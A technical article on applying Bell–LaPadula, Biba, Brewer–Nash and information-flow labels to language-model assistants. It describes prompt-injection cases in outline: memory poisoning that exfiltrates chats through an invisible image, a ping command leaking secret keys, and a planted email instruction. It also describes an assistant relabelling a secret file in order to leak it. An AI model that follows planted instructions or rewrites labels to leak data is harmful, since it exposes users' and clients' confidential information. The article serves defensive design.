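# Bell–LaPadula, Brewer–Nash and information-flow control for language-model systems

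## What labels are and what happens when a model reads labelled text

Formal models in computer security define where information may go after a program has read it. The Bell–LaPadula model of 1973 ranks data by secrecy, as armies do. The Brewer–Nash model of 1989 keeps the files of competing clients apart. Information-flow control, a wider family of techniques, attaches labels to data and carries them through a computation to its output. Researchers have recently applied these ideas to assistants that run on large language models. Such an assistant can read a client's file, a web page and a colleague's email together and write a single answer from them, and it is not obvious which of the older guarantees still hold for that answer.

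Suppose an advisory firm has three clients, Bank A, Bank B and Oil Company A. The banks compete. One assistant serves the whole staff and can search every client's files. An analyst asks for a market briefing, and the assistant retrieves a file from each client and writes a page. The firm must then decide who may read the page. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) describes a similar problem for consultants, who must not see inside information from two banks, or from two oil companies, because it would create a conflict of interest and let them profit privately from what they know. Brewer and Nash devised their model for consulting.

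### The model call, the context and the agent loop

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The output of a model call is therefore a sample from a probability distribution over texts, so two identical calls may return answers that differ in wording or substance.

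The text given to a model is its *context*. The model can use only this text and what it learned in training, so an assistant can discuss Bank A's loan book only if the relevant pages are in its context. In retrieval, a search program looks for documents that match the request and adds them to the context alongside the request.

Most assistants can also use tools. The application gives the model a list of them (search the files, send an email), and the model outputs either a reply in prose or a request to run one of the tools with certain arguments. Both are strings of tokens. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that the application decides whether to execute the request. A security check can therefore run before the tool does.

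The *agent loop* repeats such calls. The application sends the model the conversation so far. If the model requests a tool, the application runs it, appends the result and sends the conversation back. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer. For the briefing, the first three passes might produce searches of Bank A's folder, Bank B's and the oil company's, in that order, and the fourth might produce the briefing's text. The application keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (developer's instructions, user, model or tool), but it flattens the list into one string before every call. By the fourth pass, that string holds all three files. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) therefore defines the context at any step as the concatenation of all earlier inputs, outputs and model reasoning.

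Some assistants also have a memory, made up of notes that the application stores during one conversation and feeds into later ones. A malicious instruction in these notes can therefore keep affecting later conversations. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app in which a malicious document or website planted an instruction in the app's "Memories". From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by hiding them in the address of an invisible image.

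### Users, subjects and objects

A *user* is a person. A *subject* is a running program that reads and writes data on behalf of a user, and an *object* is anything that holds information, such as a file, a record or a message. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) also counts people as subjects. Sandhu reserves the term for programs, which is useful because one person can run several subjects with different rights. For example, someone with a top-secret clearance may log in at the secret level, and the programs in that session get only secret-level rights.

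On this reading, the firm's assistant is many subjects, because each conversation is a separate run for a separate employee, even though the same model answers all of them. An ordinary call does not change the model, so two conversations do not affect each other through it. They do affect each other if both write to the same memory. Like any other object, that memory needs a *label*, a mark that records how secret the data is, who may read it, or how far to trust its source.

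Under *discretionary* access control, the owner of an object decides who else may read it, but a subject with access can pass the contents on. Sandhu illustrates how weak this protection is. Tom lets Dick read a private file but wants to keep it from Harry. Dick can copy the file and, because he owns the copy, let Harry read it. Even if Dick is loyal, a text editor supplied by Harry can act as a Trojan horse, making the copy and giving Harry access without Dick noticing.

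*Mandatory* access control takes the decision away from users and their programs. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US standards agency's catalogue of safeguards, specifies that a subject that already has some information may not pass it to unauthorised subjects or objects, and may not change the labels. An AI assistant is in the same position as Harry's text editor, because it may do something nobody asked for even when the employee using it is honest.

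### Opening a file and passing on what it says

Access control determines whether a subject may open an object, while flow control governs where the information may go afterwards. Denning observed in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) that most mechanisms of the day controlled immediate access but did not account for the paths information could take from there. NIST still makes the same distinction, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls access control a "gate" because it can only return yes or no.

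If the analyst has permission to open all three client files, every retrieval passes the access check. An email to Bank B that quotes Bank A's lending plans also passes, because the analyst is allowed to send email.

Flow control has to act at the *sinks*, the places where data leaves the system that tracks it. Outgoing emails, shared pages and the answer on the user's screen are all sinks. *SPA* (2026), a design for assistants that persist from one request to the next, checks every item against a display policy before showing it. Other sinks are easy to overlook, such as the invisible image in the ChatGPT attack and the `ping` command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Claude Code ran this harmless-looking network command without asking for approval, so a hidden instruction in a code file could make it read secret keys and put them into a `ping`, and the address lookup would carry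 the keys to the attacker.

### Lattices and joins

A system decides whether to allow a flow by comparing two labels. X ⊑ Y means that information labelled X may flow to a place labelled Y. Denning showed that this relation must have three properties to be consistent. Information may always stay where it is, so X ⊑ X. If information may flow from X to Y and from Y to Z, it may flow from X to Z, since otherwise two permitted flows could combine to produce a forbidden one. If X and Y may each flow to the other, they are the same label. A relation with these properties is called a partial order. It is partial because some pairs of labels are incomparable, such as those on Bank A's and Bank B's files, between which information may not flow in either direction.

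Combined data needs a label too. The *join* of X and Y, written X ⊔ Y, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. That amounts to two conditions. Both X and Y may flow to X ⊔ Y, and wherever X and Y may each flow, X ⊔ Y may flow as well. A *lattice*, for present purposes, is a set of labels with such an order in which any two labels have a join. (The textbook definition also asks for a greatest lower bound of every pair, which Costa and colleagues do without.)

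The smallest useful lattice has two labels, Public and Secret, with Public ⊑ Secret. This ordering lets public facts go into a secret report but keeps secret facts out of a public one. Text that combines public and secret facts is labelled Secret, because Public ⊔ Secret = Secret.

Costa and colleagues also use a richer lattice in which the label on a document is the set of people who may read it. Let Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev be four employees, A, B, C and D for short. If {A,B,C} may read one document and {B,C,D} another, then a text that draws on both may go only to people who may read both:

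{A,B,C} ⊔ {B,C,D} = {B,C}

The join of two labels is the intersection of their reader lists, because a shorter list is a stricter label. Data may flow from one list to any list contained in it. Both documents may therefore flow only to a label contained in both lists, and the largest such label is {B,C}. The most permissive label in this lattice lists everybody, and the strictest is the empty list, which means that nobody may read the data.

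Labels can instead list what the data is about, and then the join is the union. The firm's files would carry {Bank A}, {Bank B} and {Oil Company A}, and a text drawn from all three would carry all three names. Every new client doubles the number of possible labels, but few of them matter in practice. Sandhu cites a military system with four secrecy levels and eight project categories that used 21 of its 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 possible labels.

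Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes enforcement in three steps. Software labels data as it comes in, gives derived data the join of its sources' labels, and compares labels before each tool call. A policy engine outside the model makes the comparison and allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person.

### Confidentiality, integrity and prompt injection

Confidentiality concerns who learns something, and integrity concerns who can alter it. In Sandhu's payroll example, confidentiality keeps employees from finding out the boss's salary, and integrity keeps them from changing their own. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) frames confidentiality as the question "who may observe this data?" and integrity as "what sources influenced this data?"

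Confidentiality and integrity labels use the same mathematics. The usual integrity lattice has two labels, with Trusted ⊑ Untrusted. Trusted data may go anywhere, untrusted data may not go where trusted data is required, and a mixture of the two is untrusted. If a label instead lists possible writers, the join is the union of the lists, because anyone who could have written to either source could have influenced the result. For example, {A,B,C} ⊔ {B,C,D} = {A,B,C,D}.

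Integrity matters for assistants mainly because of *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the assistant will read, such as a web page or an email. The model receives them in the same string as the user's request and may carry them out. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarize recent emails on a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. With integrity labels, that email makes the whole context untrusted, and a policy can forbid sending anything based on an untrusted context. Confidentiality labels alone would not stop the assistant from following the planted instruction, but they would limit the damage, because the message could go only to people already allowed to read it.

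Information can also leak without an attacker. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an assistant to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is not yet allowed to see the figures. Once the assistant has read both emails, anything it writes carries the label {Alex, Priya} ⊔ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, and the check prevents it from replying to Marco on its own.

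### No program text says which input mattered

To give derived data the join of its sources' labels, one must know what the sources were. In an ordinary program, one can often tell from the text. After `c := a + b` and `d := a`, for example, c takes the join of the labels of a and b, while d takes the label of a. Denning describes how a compiler can check this automatically.

A model call has no such text. The model computes each new token from the whole context, by arithmetic on a vast number of learned values. Any input token may affect any output token, and no line of code records which did. If the briefing says that regional lenders are about to tighten credit, that may come from Bank A's file, Bank B's, both, or the model's training. A word-for-word match with a line in one file makes the source fairly clear, but the lack of a match proves little, since models paraphrase and a file can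 also affect what the model leaves out. Asking the model for its sources only produces more output from the same context. If a sentence changes when the call is run again without Bank B's file, that doesn't show the file was its source, because the wording varies between runs anyway. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests measuring how removing or altering an input shifts the whole distribution of the agent's actions, and lists this as one of the problems still to be researched.

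It is also unclear what should carry a label. Conventional systems label variables, files or processes. A language model's context is a stream of tokens, and nothing in the tokens marks where one client's information stops and another's starts. Practical designs can instead use the boundaries between messages or the web address a passage came from.

Without a more precise way to track which inputs influenced a model's output, the default is to assume that all of them did. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give generated text the join of the labels on everything that went into the call, and describe this as a conservative over-approximation. The assumption predates language models. Sandhu says that without knowing what an ordinary program does, one must assume that whatever it reads flows into whatever it writes.

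Suppose only Bank A's team may read Bank A's file, only Bank B's team may read Bank B's, and nobody belongs to both teams. The join of the two labels is then an empty list of readers, so nobody may read the assistant's briefing, including the analyst. If the assistant saves a summary to memory, the design in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) gives the summary the join of the labels on all the records it draws on. In the simulations in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026), an agent with memory keeps every label it has encountered, so each task starts from the strictest label of the previous one. This steady rise in restrictions is known as label creep.

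## Bell–LaPadula: no reading up, no writing down

Label creep follows from the rule that a program which has read secret text may not write to a less secret place. The rule comes from a series of reports that D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote in the 1970s at MITRE, a research organisation working for the US Air Force. They wanted people with different clearances to be able to share one computer, with some assurance that nobody would see files above their clearance.

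### Labels, states and three rules

A Bell–LaPadula label has two parts, a rank and a set of categories. The ranks form a ladder, for example Public < Internal < Confidential. The categories stand for projects or clients, and people get a category only if their work requires it, a condition the military calls need-to-know. One label *dominates* another if its rank is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's:

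(r₁, C₁) dominates (r₂, C₂) if r₁ ≥ r₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂

L₁ dominates L₂ exactly when L₂ ⊑ L₁. Confidential/{Bank A} dominates plain Internal. Despite its higher rank, it does not dominate Internal/{Bank B}, because it lacks the category Bank B. The join of Confidential/{Bank A} and Internal/{Bank B} has the higher rank and both categories, so it is Confidential/{Bank A, Bank B}.

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) describes a computer as a machine that changes state as it answers requests. A state is a triple (b, M, f). The set b contains the current accesses, each a pair of a subject and an object it has open. The access matrix M lists what each subject may do with each object. The function f gives every subject and object a label, which consists of a rank and categories. A state is secure if, for every pair in b, the subject's label dominates the object's. If any pair fails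 this test, the state is a "compromise".

This first version had no rule about writing, and could hardly have had one, because b did not record whether a subject had opened an object to read it or to change it. But Bell and LaPadula saw the danger. A program that can append to a file may add information more secret than the file's classification, and a reader cleared for the file but not for the information will then see it.

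Later versions added the mode of access to b, making each entry a triple (s, o, x) of subject, object and mode. They also gave each subject a clearance f_s(s) and a *current level* f_c(s), and required the clearance to dominate the current level. McLean (1985), in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, restates the 1976 version compactly. A state is secure if every entry in b obeys three rules.

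The *simple-security rule* forbids reading up. If the mode shows the object's contents, the subject's clearance must dominate the object's label. The *star-property* forbids writing down, and it uses the subject's current level:

| Mode | Shows contents | Changes contents | What the star-property requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| read | yes | no | f_c(s) dominates f_o(o) |
| append | no | yes | f_o(o) dominates f_c(s) |
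| write | yes | yes | f_o(o) = f_c(s) |

Here f_o(o) is the object's label. The write mode includes reading, so both conditions apply and the two labels must be equal. Last, the *discretionary rule* requires the mode x to appear in the matrix cell for s and o. A file's owner can therefore deny access to a colleague who has the clearance, but cannot grant access to one who lacks it.

### Why the write rule applies to programs

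Bell–LaPadula does not stop someone with clearance for Bank A's file from reading it and repeating it to a colleague. The employer has vetted that person and relies on them to keep quiet, but it has not vetted every program that runs with their rights. One of those programs may be a Trojan horse like the text editor in Sandhu's example.

The third volume of *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) sets out the argument for the star-property. A subject that can read one object and write to a less secret one might copy information from the first into the second. The second object's label would then no longer match its contents, and the system would base later decisions on an incorrect label. To prevent this, the system must forbid that combination of accesses. Bell was concerned about accidents, such as bugs and unexpected side effects of a program, as well as malice.

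The argument holds only if the subject might mix the two kinds of information. Bell therefore exempted *trusted subjects*, such as a program that prepares documents for release, but only once they had been shown not to cause the leak that the rule exists to prevent. Nobody can show this for a language model with both kinds of information in its context, because any part of the context may affect any part of the output. An assistant's session is therefore an untrusted subject, however honest its user is. If the user reads the answer and retypes a sentence from it in a public channel, that is the user's own decision, which Bell–LaPadula does not restrict.

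### The Basic Security Theorem and System Z

The *Basic Security Theorem* reduces the security of a whole system to checks on single steps. A system is secure, meaning that every state it can reach is secure, if and only if it starts in a secure state and no step adds or keeps any access that breaks one of the three rules under the labels in force after that step.

The proof is by induction. The first state is secure by assumption. If one state is secure, the next can be insecure only because of a new access or an old access that a change of labels has made improper, and the two conditions rule out both.

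McLean showed in 1985 that this theorem gives no reason to trust systems built on the model, although many people had thought it did. He replaced the star-property with its reverse, under which a program may write to an object only if the program's current level dominates the object's. A program can then copy secrets into unclassified files or, in McLean's example, into the *Washington Post*. The theorem still holds, with essentially the same proof. It would hold for almost any definition of a secure state, because it depends only on the states coming one after another.

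Two years later, *Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) gave a sharper example, System Z, which starts in a secure state and has a single operation. Whenever a subject asks for any access to an object, the system lowers every subject and object to the lowest level, enters the permission in M and adds the access to b. Suppose a visitor with Public clearance asks for Bank A's loan file. The file becomes Public, the visitor stays Public, and the matrix permits the access. Everyone can now read everything, but the new state still counts as secure because all three rules hold.

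The 1973 report had already allowed this. Its first theorem kept all labels fixed, but a revised theorem let clearances rise and object classifications fall, and Bell and LaPadula concluded that such changes cause no compromise. Relabelling every client file as Public would therefore count as safe by their standard.

Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, replied that "secure" in the model had only ever meant satisfying the three rules, not everything people understand by security, and that a designer who does not want System Z's operation can leave it out. If the model needs an explicit prohibition, he wrote, it is the principle of *tranquility*, under which the label of an object in use does not change. One of the earlier reports had included this principle. McLean had already considered and rejected this defence. The 1976 report does not mention tranquility, and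 one of its rules for Multics, the operating system to which it applied the model, violates the principle. McLean also thought that a model with no changes of level would be too confining to use.

System Z shows that a definition applied to one state at a time cannot distinguish a file that was always public from a secret that became public a second ago. Tranquility closes that gap by also restricting the transitions between states. It doesn't fix the theorem, which still holds for McLean's reversed write rule even when every label is fixed. Bell's defence is fair for an analytical tool, but it means that protection depends on whoever can change the labels. McLean's own attempt at rules for safe transitions let an object's level fall as long as nobody had it open, which he admitted could obviously lead to breaches. Multics addressed the problem by making relabelling a privilege. According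 to *Multics Design Document MDD-002*, a label could otherwise change only when the object was returned to the system, for example through deletion.

An assistant that can edit sensitivity labels has the same flaw as System Z. It can relabel the loan file as Internal and then quote it in an Internal channel, and every state satisfies the three rules. The model must therefore be unable to change labels, or its changes must go through a separate check.

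### Biba's integrity model

The star-property forbids writing down but allows writing up, so a session at Public may append to a Confidential file that it cannot read. This leaks no secrets, but it can let a stranger's text into a client's records. Kenneth Biba's integrity model, published in a 1977 MITRE report, addresses this by reversing the rules and applying them to integrity labels. Under Biba's *strict integrity* policy, a subject may read an object only if the object's integrity level dominates the subject's, and may write to it only if the subject's level dominates the object's. The slogans become "no reading down" and "no writing up".

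Windows Vista used a policy from this family. Internet Explorer ran at the Low level by default, so that an attacker who took over the browser should not be able to change system files.

Biba also described a *low-water-mark* policy, in which a subject's integrity falls to that of the least trustworthy object it has read. Costa and colleagues apply the same idea to an assistant, whose whole context becomes untrusted once it includes an email from outside. Biba's *ring* policy lets a subject read anything without changing its level, which assumes that the subject handles its inputs correctly. Prompt injection breaks that assumption, so the ring policy is a poor fit for a language model that reads web pages.

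The two models need separate labels. If one label served for both secrecy and integrity, a subject could read or write an object only when their labels were equal, because each would have to dominate the other. No information could then move between levels.

### One session at a fixed or a floating level

A designer can apply Bell–LaPadula to an assistant by giving each conversation the clearance of the employee using it. Searching a folder or posting to a channel is then a request for access. The designer still has to choose the conversation's current level.

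Suppose Ana has the clearance Confidential/{Bank A} and asks the assistant for a short market note. The assistant reads a central bank's Public statement, then an Internal memo with the firm's forecast, then Bank A's loan file, labelled Confidential/{Bank A}. It then tries to post the note to a channel labelled Internal. Posting is an append, so the channel's label must dominate the session's current level.

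The simplest choice is to fix the level at Ana's clearance for the whole session. Ana could also choose a lower fixed level, such as Internal, when the session starts. Alternatively, the level can float. It starts at Public, and after each document it becomes the join of its old value and the document's label:

new level = old level ⊔ label of the document

A level that rises in this way and never falls is called a *high-water mark*. It cannot rise above Ana's clearance, because her clearance dominates the level of every document she may open and therefore the join of those levels.

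| Step | Fixed at Confidential/{Bank A} | Fixed at Internal | Floating from Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the Public statement | allowed | allowed | allowed, level stays Public |
| 2. Read the Internal memo | allowed | allowed | allowed, level becomes Internal |
| 3. Read the Confidential/{Bank A} file | allowed | blocked | allowed, level becomes Confidential/{Bank A} |
| 4. Post to the Internal channel | blocked | allowed | blocked |

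The rules in the first and last columns block the same step here, but they differ if the assistant posts earlier. A session fixed at Ana's clearance can never post to the Internal channel, even if it has read only the Public statement, whereas a session with a floating level can post there at any point before step 3. Ana's clearance always dominates the floating level, so any post allowed at the fixed level is also allowed at the floating one.

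With a floating level, every read has a side effect. If a broad search returns one paragraph of the loan file, the session can no longer post to the Internal channel for the rest of the conversation, and Ana may not know why. When the destination is known in advance, as it is here, fixing the level at Internal works better. The assistant writes its note from the first two documents and can post it. The note may be less useful without Bank A's figures, but the channel's readers were not entitled to them. If Ana wants the figures for herself, either of the other settings will work, because her own screen can receive anything up to her clearance.

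None of these settings deals with the conflict of interest between the banks. A consultant whose clearance lists both banks may read both files, because the categories do not depend on what someone has already read. Brewer and Nash designed their model for this case.

A more awkward problem is deciding when a subject may lower its level again. In Bell's 1974 version, a subject may change its current level if its clearance dominates the new level and all its open accesses are compatible with that level. This rule suits a program that keeps a file open for as long as it uses the contents. But an assistant's search tool opens the loan file, copies the text into the context and closes the file. By step 4 the set b contains no read access to the loan file, so the session could lower its level to Internal and post what it had read.

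McLean noticed this difficulty in 1987. If programs have no memory, he wrote, the star-property is too strict, because a program that has closed a secret file can no longer leak it. If they do, letting them lower their level freely is obviously a problem. The only reading he could make sense of was that a program remembers things until its current level changes, and then forgets them. An ordinary program would need some way to guarantee that it forgets. For an assistant, the surrounding software can ensure this by starting a new conversation with an empty context. Notes saved to memory would have to keep their labels, or the assistant would read the secret back into the new conversation.

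Under these conditions, the star-property does not depend on how the model behaves. The check is based on which documents entered the context and where the output is going, so the result is the same whether the model quotes the loan file, paraphrases it or ignores it. It does not control *covert channels*, which are ways of signalling without writing to a forbidden object, such as the timing of an action that others can see.

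### Agent systems that adopt the model by name

Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005) reports that multilevel operating systems implementing the Bell–LaPadula model rarely gave their military and intelligence customers the security they wanted, and that high costs and a small market kept them out of commercial products. Some designers of AI agents have nevertheless returned to the model.

*enclawed* (Metere, 2026) adopts Bell–LaPadula most directly. It is a hardened version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that connects language models to chat services and tools. Metere chose Bell–LaPadula over Biba, Brewer–Nash and several other models because the intended customers, such as hospitals, banks and defence contractors, worry most about disclosure, and because dominance is easy to compute and verify. Each label has a rank, a set of compartments (Bell–LaPadula's categories) and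 a set of release restrictions. The code compares labels for reading and writing and can compute their join. An organisation can define its own ranks or choose a ready-made set. The healthcare set runs from Public through Internal to three grades of protected medical and research data.

The comparison needs a clearance for the subject, which enclawed does not supply, so the organisation has to connect its own identity system and attach a clearance to every session. The design also assumes a single user with the organisation's highest level of trust, so the rule against reading up would seldom refuse that user anything. The rule against writing down matters more, but Metere does not explain how a model's output acquires the labels of the documents in its context. Without that step, the system has no reliable label to compare at the sink.

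Much of enclawed's protection against disclosure comes from other mechanisms. In its strict mode it blocks connections to outside hosts unless the organisation has approved them, and it is meant to run with models on local machines. A scanner searches outgoing text for classification markings, passwords and card numbers, though Metere acknowledges that it cannot recognise a paraphrase. All 356 of the project's tests pass, including 95 simulated attacks on targets such as signatures, audit logs and the network guard. They show that the code around the model works as intended, but not that a label stays attached to a sentence after it is reworded. Testing also uncovered a small breach of tranquility, in which other code could add compartments to a label after the system had supposedly frozen it. Metere's firm also sells a proprietary companion product.

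Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, cites Bell–LaPadula as the theoretical foundation of mandatory access control. The design mainly takes from it the principle that the policy must sit where the program it restricts cannot override it. Fokou treats the language model as fully untrusted and puts a validator in a separate process between the model and its tools. Data carries labels for its sensitivity and source from one tool call to the next, so the validator can detect when a password read in one step is about to be sent out in another. This tracking also draws on later work on information-flow control.

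Fokou tested the design by bypassing the model and sending 280 hostile tool calls straight to the validator, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. In its default configuration, the validator blocked all but three of the calls (98.9%) and did not block any legitimate actions. The strictest configuration blocked all 280. This is a sensible way to test a reference monitor because the result does not depend on how well the model resists manipulation. But the validator combines fixed rules, classifiers and a language model's judgement, so the score does not measure how well the labels alone prevent writing down.

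## Brewer–Nash: access that depends on what has already been read

Under Bell–LaPadula, an analyst's clearance and a file's label determine whether the analyst may open Bank B's file. The advisory firm must also consider whether the analyst has already opened Bank A's. Financial firms call such a rule a Chinese Wall, and *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) gives it a mathematical form. In Britain, the Stock Exchange's version had the authority of law, and a firm that enforced it properly had a defence against certain criminal charges.

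### Datasets, conflict classes and the record of past access

In the model, each object holds information about a single company. All the objects about one company make up its *company dataset*, and the datasets of competing companies make up a *conflict-of-interest class*. Each object r has a label with two parts, its class x_r and its dataset y_r. Objects in the same dataset share a class. The advisory firm has a class of banks, which contains the datasets of Bank A and Bank B, and a class of oil companies, which contains only the dataset of Oil Company A.

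Brewer and Nash use "subject" for a person together with every program acting for that person. "Analyst" is a clearer word for this combination.

The system records what each analyst has opened in a matrix N, with a row for every analyst and a column for every object. The entry N(u, r) is false until analyst u opens object r, and true from then on. The read rule consults the analyst's row. Analyst u may open object r if and only if, for every object c that u has already opened,

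x_c ≠ x_r or y_c = y_r

An analyst may read an object only if each object they have already read belongs to the same company's dataset or to a different conflict-of-interest class. A new analyst has read nothing, so the first request always succeeds.

Suppose Ana opens Bank A's file and then Oil Company A's. If she now asks for Bank B's file, the system refuses, because she has already opened a file from a different dataset in the same class. She could have opened either bank's file first, but opening one permanently blocks her access to the other.

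Two theorems follow from the read rule. Once an analyst has opened an object, they can open another only if it is in the same dataset or in a different class (T1). An analyst can therefore have access to at most one dataset in each class (T2). To prove T1, suppose that an analyst has opened two competitors' files. This is a contradiction, because the read rule would have refused the second request.

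### The write rule and the sanitized dataset

The read rule still allows information to leak indirectly. Ana has opened files on Bank A and Oil Company A, while Carla has opened files on Bank B and Oil Company A. If Ana, or a program running for her, copies a line from Bank A's file into Oil Company A's file, Carla can read about Bank A without opening its dataset.

The write rule closes this route. Analyst u may write to object b if and only if u may open b and has not opened any object a for which

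y_a ≠ y_b and y_a ≠ y₀

Here y₀ is the dataset for *sanitized* information, which is client data disguised so that readers cannot tell which company it came from. The rule lets an analyst write to a dataset only if every unsanitized file the analyst has opened belongs to that dataset. Brewer and Nash derive from this that unsanitized information stays within its own company's dataset, while sanitized information may flow anywhere (T4).

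The sanitized dataset disguises the companies its information came from, so that analysts can compare a client with its rivals, which the read rule would otherwise prevent. It is the only member of its own conflict-of-interest class, so reading it never creates a conflict. Brewer and Nash recognise that sanitization fails if readers can work out the source, but they leave inference out of the model and "assume that sanitization is possible", adding that experience had borne this out. The assumption would need to be checked separately for data sanitized by a language model.

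The write rule also stops the people best placed to sanitize data from doing so. An analyst who has opened Bank A's file cannot write to y₀, because Bank A's dataset is neither the target nor sanitized. Whoever prepares sanitized data must work outside the rules, much like Bell's trusted subjects.

### Nine companies and three analysts

Under Theorem T3, if a class contains n company datasets, the firm needs at least n analysts so that each object is accessible to at least one of them. The largest class therefore sets a minimum number of analysts for the whole firm.

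Brewer and Nash illustrate the model with three classes of three companies each. An analyst can end up with one company from each class, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 permitted combinations. Three analysts are enough to cover all nine datasets, for example like this:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-A | dataset 1 | dataset 2 | dataset 3 |
| User-B | dataset 4 | dataset 8 | dataset 6 |
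| User-C | dataset 7 | dataset 5 | dataset 9 |

Three analysts are enough only if someone coordinates their choices. If each chose at random, they would cover all three companies in a given class with probability 6/27, and all nine datasets with probability (6/27)³, or about 1%. Brewer and Nash describe five analysts who each take a different car maker but all choose the same oil company, which leaves nobody to advise its competitor. N records every read permanently, so the firm would have to bring in someone new.

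### Fixed clearances and free choice

Brewer and Nash argue that Bell–LaPadula cannot properly express this policy. They first translate the policy by making each dataset a category and giving each analyst one of the 27 combinations as a need-to-know. Both Bell–LaPadula rules then produce the correct access decisions, but management has to choose each analyst's companies in advance.

Suppose User-B falls ill and management wants User-A to take over dataset 8. User-A's list already contains dataset 2, from the same class. Replacing 2 with 8 is safe only if User-A has never opened 2, and Bell–LaPadula does not record whether a user has opened a dataset. Management could instead put all nine categories on everyone's list. That restores the free choice, but nothing stops an analyst from reading two competitors' datasets. Brewer and Nash conclude that Bell–LaPadula can express either the mandatory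 part of the policy or the free choice, but not both.

Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, disputed this conclusion and found a more practical fault in the original write rule. An analyst who has read one client's dataset can write only to that dataset. After reading a second client's dataset, the analyst cannot write at all, even to file a report on either client, because the rule forbids writing to one dataset after reading unsanitized data from another.

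Sandhu attributes the fault to using one word for people and programs. As in Bell–LaPadula, the limit on writing should apply only to programs. Sandhu therefore places a *principal* between the user and the subject. A principal is an identity under which a user logs in for a particular piece of work, and each subject runs for one principal. John may work for both Bank A and an oil company, as long as no single program handles both companies' data.

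In Sandhu's version, the label on an object is a vector with one position for each conflict-of-interest class. Each position names a company or contains ⊥, meaning that the object holds nothing about that class. For the advisory firm, Bank A's files carry [Bank A, ⊥], Oil Company A's carry [⊥, Oil Company A], and public documents carry [⊥, ⊥]. One label dominates another if, in every position, the two agree or the second has ⊥. Two labels are *compatible* if, wherever they differ, at least one of them has ⊥. The join of compatible labels keeps every company named in either:

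[Bank A, ⊥] ⊔ [⊥, Oil Company A] = [Bank A, Oil Company A]

Incompatible labels join to a special top label, SYSHIGH:

[Bank A, ⊥] ⊔ [Bank B, ⊥] = SYSHIGH

No subject ever has the label SYSHIGH, so no subject can read data with that label. Every pair of labels now has a join, and the policy is a lattice. The firm needs only seven labels, and the example with nine companies needs 4³ + 1 = 65.

The free choice comes from a label on the user that can rise but never fall. Ana starts at [⊥, ⊥]. When she takes on Bank A, her label becomes [Bank A, ⊥], and she can log in at either that label or [⊥, ⊥]. When she adds Oil Company A, her label rises to [Bank A, Oil Company A], which gives her two more logins, one for the oil company alone and one for both clients. The system blocks any step that would take her to SYSHIGH. Each login has a fixed label, and so does every program she starts from it. The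 ordinary Bell–LaPadula rules apply to those programs. A program labelled [Bank A, ⊥] can read public documents and can read and write Bank A's files, but cannot open Oil Company A's.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as Bell–LaPadula. Brewer and Nash are right that a clearance fixed in advance cannot enforce their policy. Sandhu's rising user label summarizes past reads, so it supplies the information that was missing when User-B fell ill. The access rules are still Bell–LaPadula's, but the clearance now depends on history. Sandhu's lattice can also classify a report on both Bank A and Oil Company A, which the 1989 model cannot do because it assigns every object to one dataset. The report is labeled [Bank A, Oil Company A], and only people who may see both clients' data can read it.

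### Conflicts that do not sort into classes

Conflict-of-interest classes require conflict to be transitive. If X competes with Y and Y with Z, all three must be in one class, so the model treats X and Z as competitors too. Lin (1989), in *Chinese wall security policy*, objected that real conflicts need not be transitive. *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (Capozucca, Horne and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two readers who may each have a conflict of interest with an author but not with each other. Lin proposed recording conflicts as a general relation between datasets, and a later Unix implementation did so with a matrix.

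Suppose the advisory firm gains a fourth client, a holding company that owns a bank and a chain of petrol stations. The holding company competes with Bank A, Bank B and Oil Company A, but the oil company competes with neither bank. Putting all four in one class would stop Ana from advising both Bank A and Oil Company A, and the firm would need four analysts. If the firm recorded conflicts pair by pair, it would need only three analysts, one for the holding company, one for Bank A and Oil Company A, and one for Bank B.

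Sandhu's vectors have one position per class, so they do not fit such a relation. Labelling each piece of data with the set of companies it draws on instead preserves the lattice. The join of two labels is their union if no two companies in the union compete, and SYSHIGH otherwise.

The write rule had critics besides Sandhu. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, relaxes it and lets the conflict relation change over time, adding walls to block the indirect flows that writing creates. This permits more writing, but the new walls can restrict other people's access. Capozucca and colleagues sketch a policy in which one person's write gives a dataset new conflicts, and another person then loses access to a file they could previously access.

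### Reading that takes away the right to write

Capozucca and colleagues checked the original model's theorems by computer and found that Brewer and Nash had left the meaning of write access unclear. If permission to write includes permission to read, writing to a client's file counts as an access to that client. If it does not, a new analyst may add material to any client's files until they first read client data, because until then they have no client secrets to leak. Both interpretations preserve confidentiality, and one system can use both.

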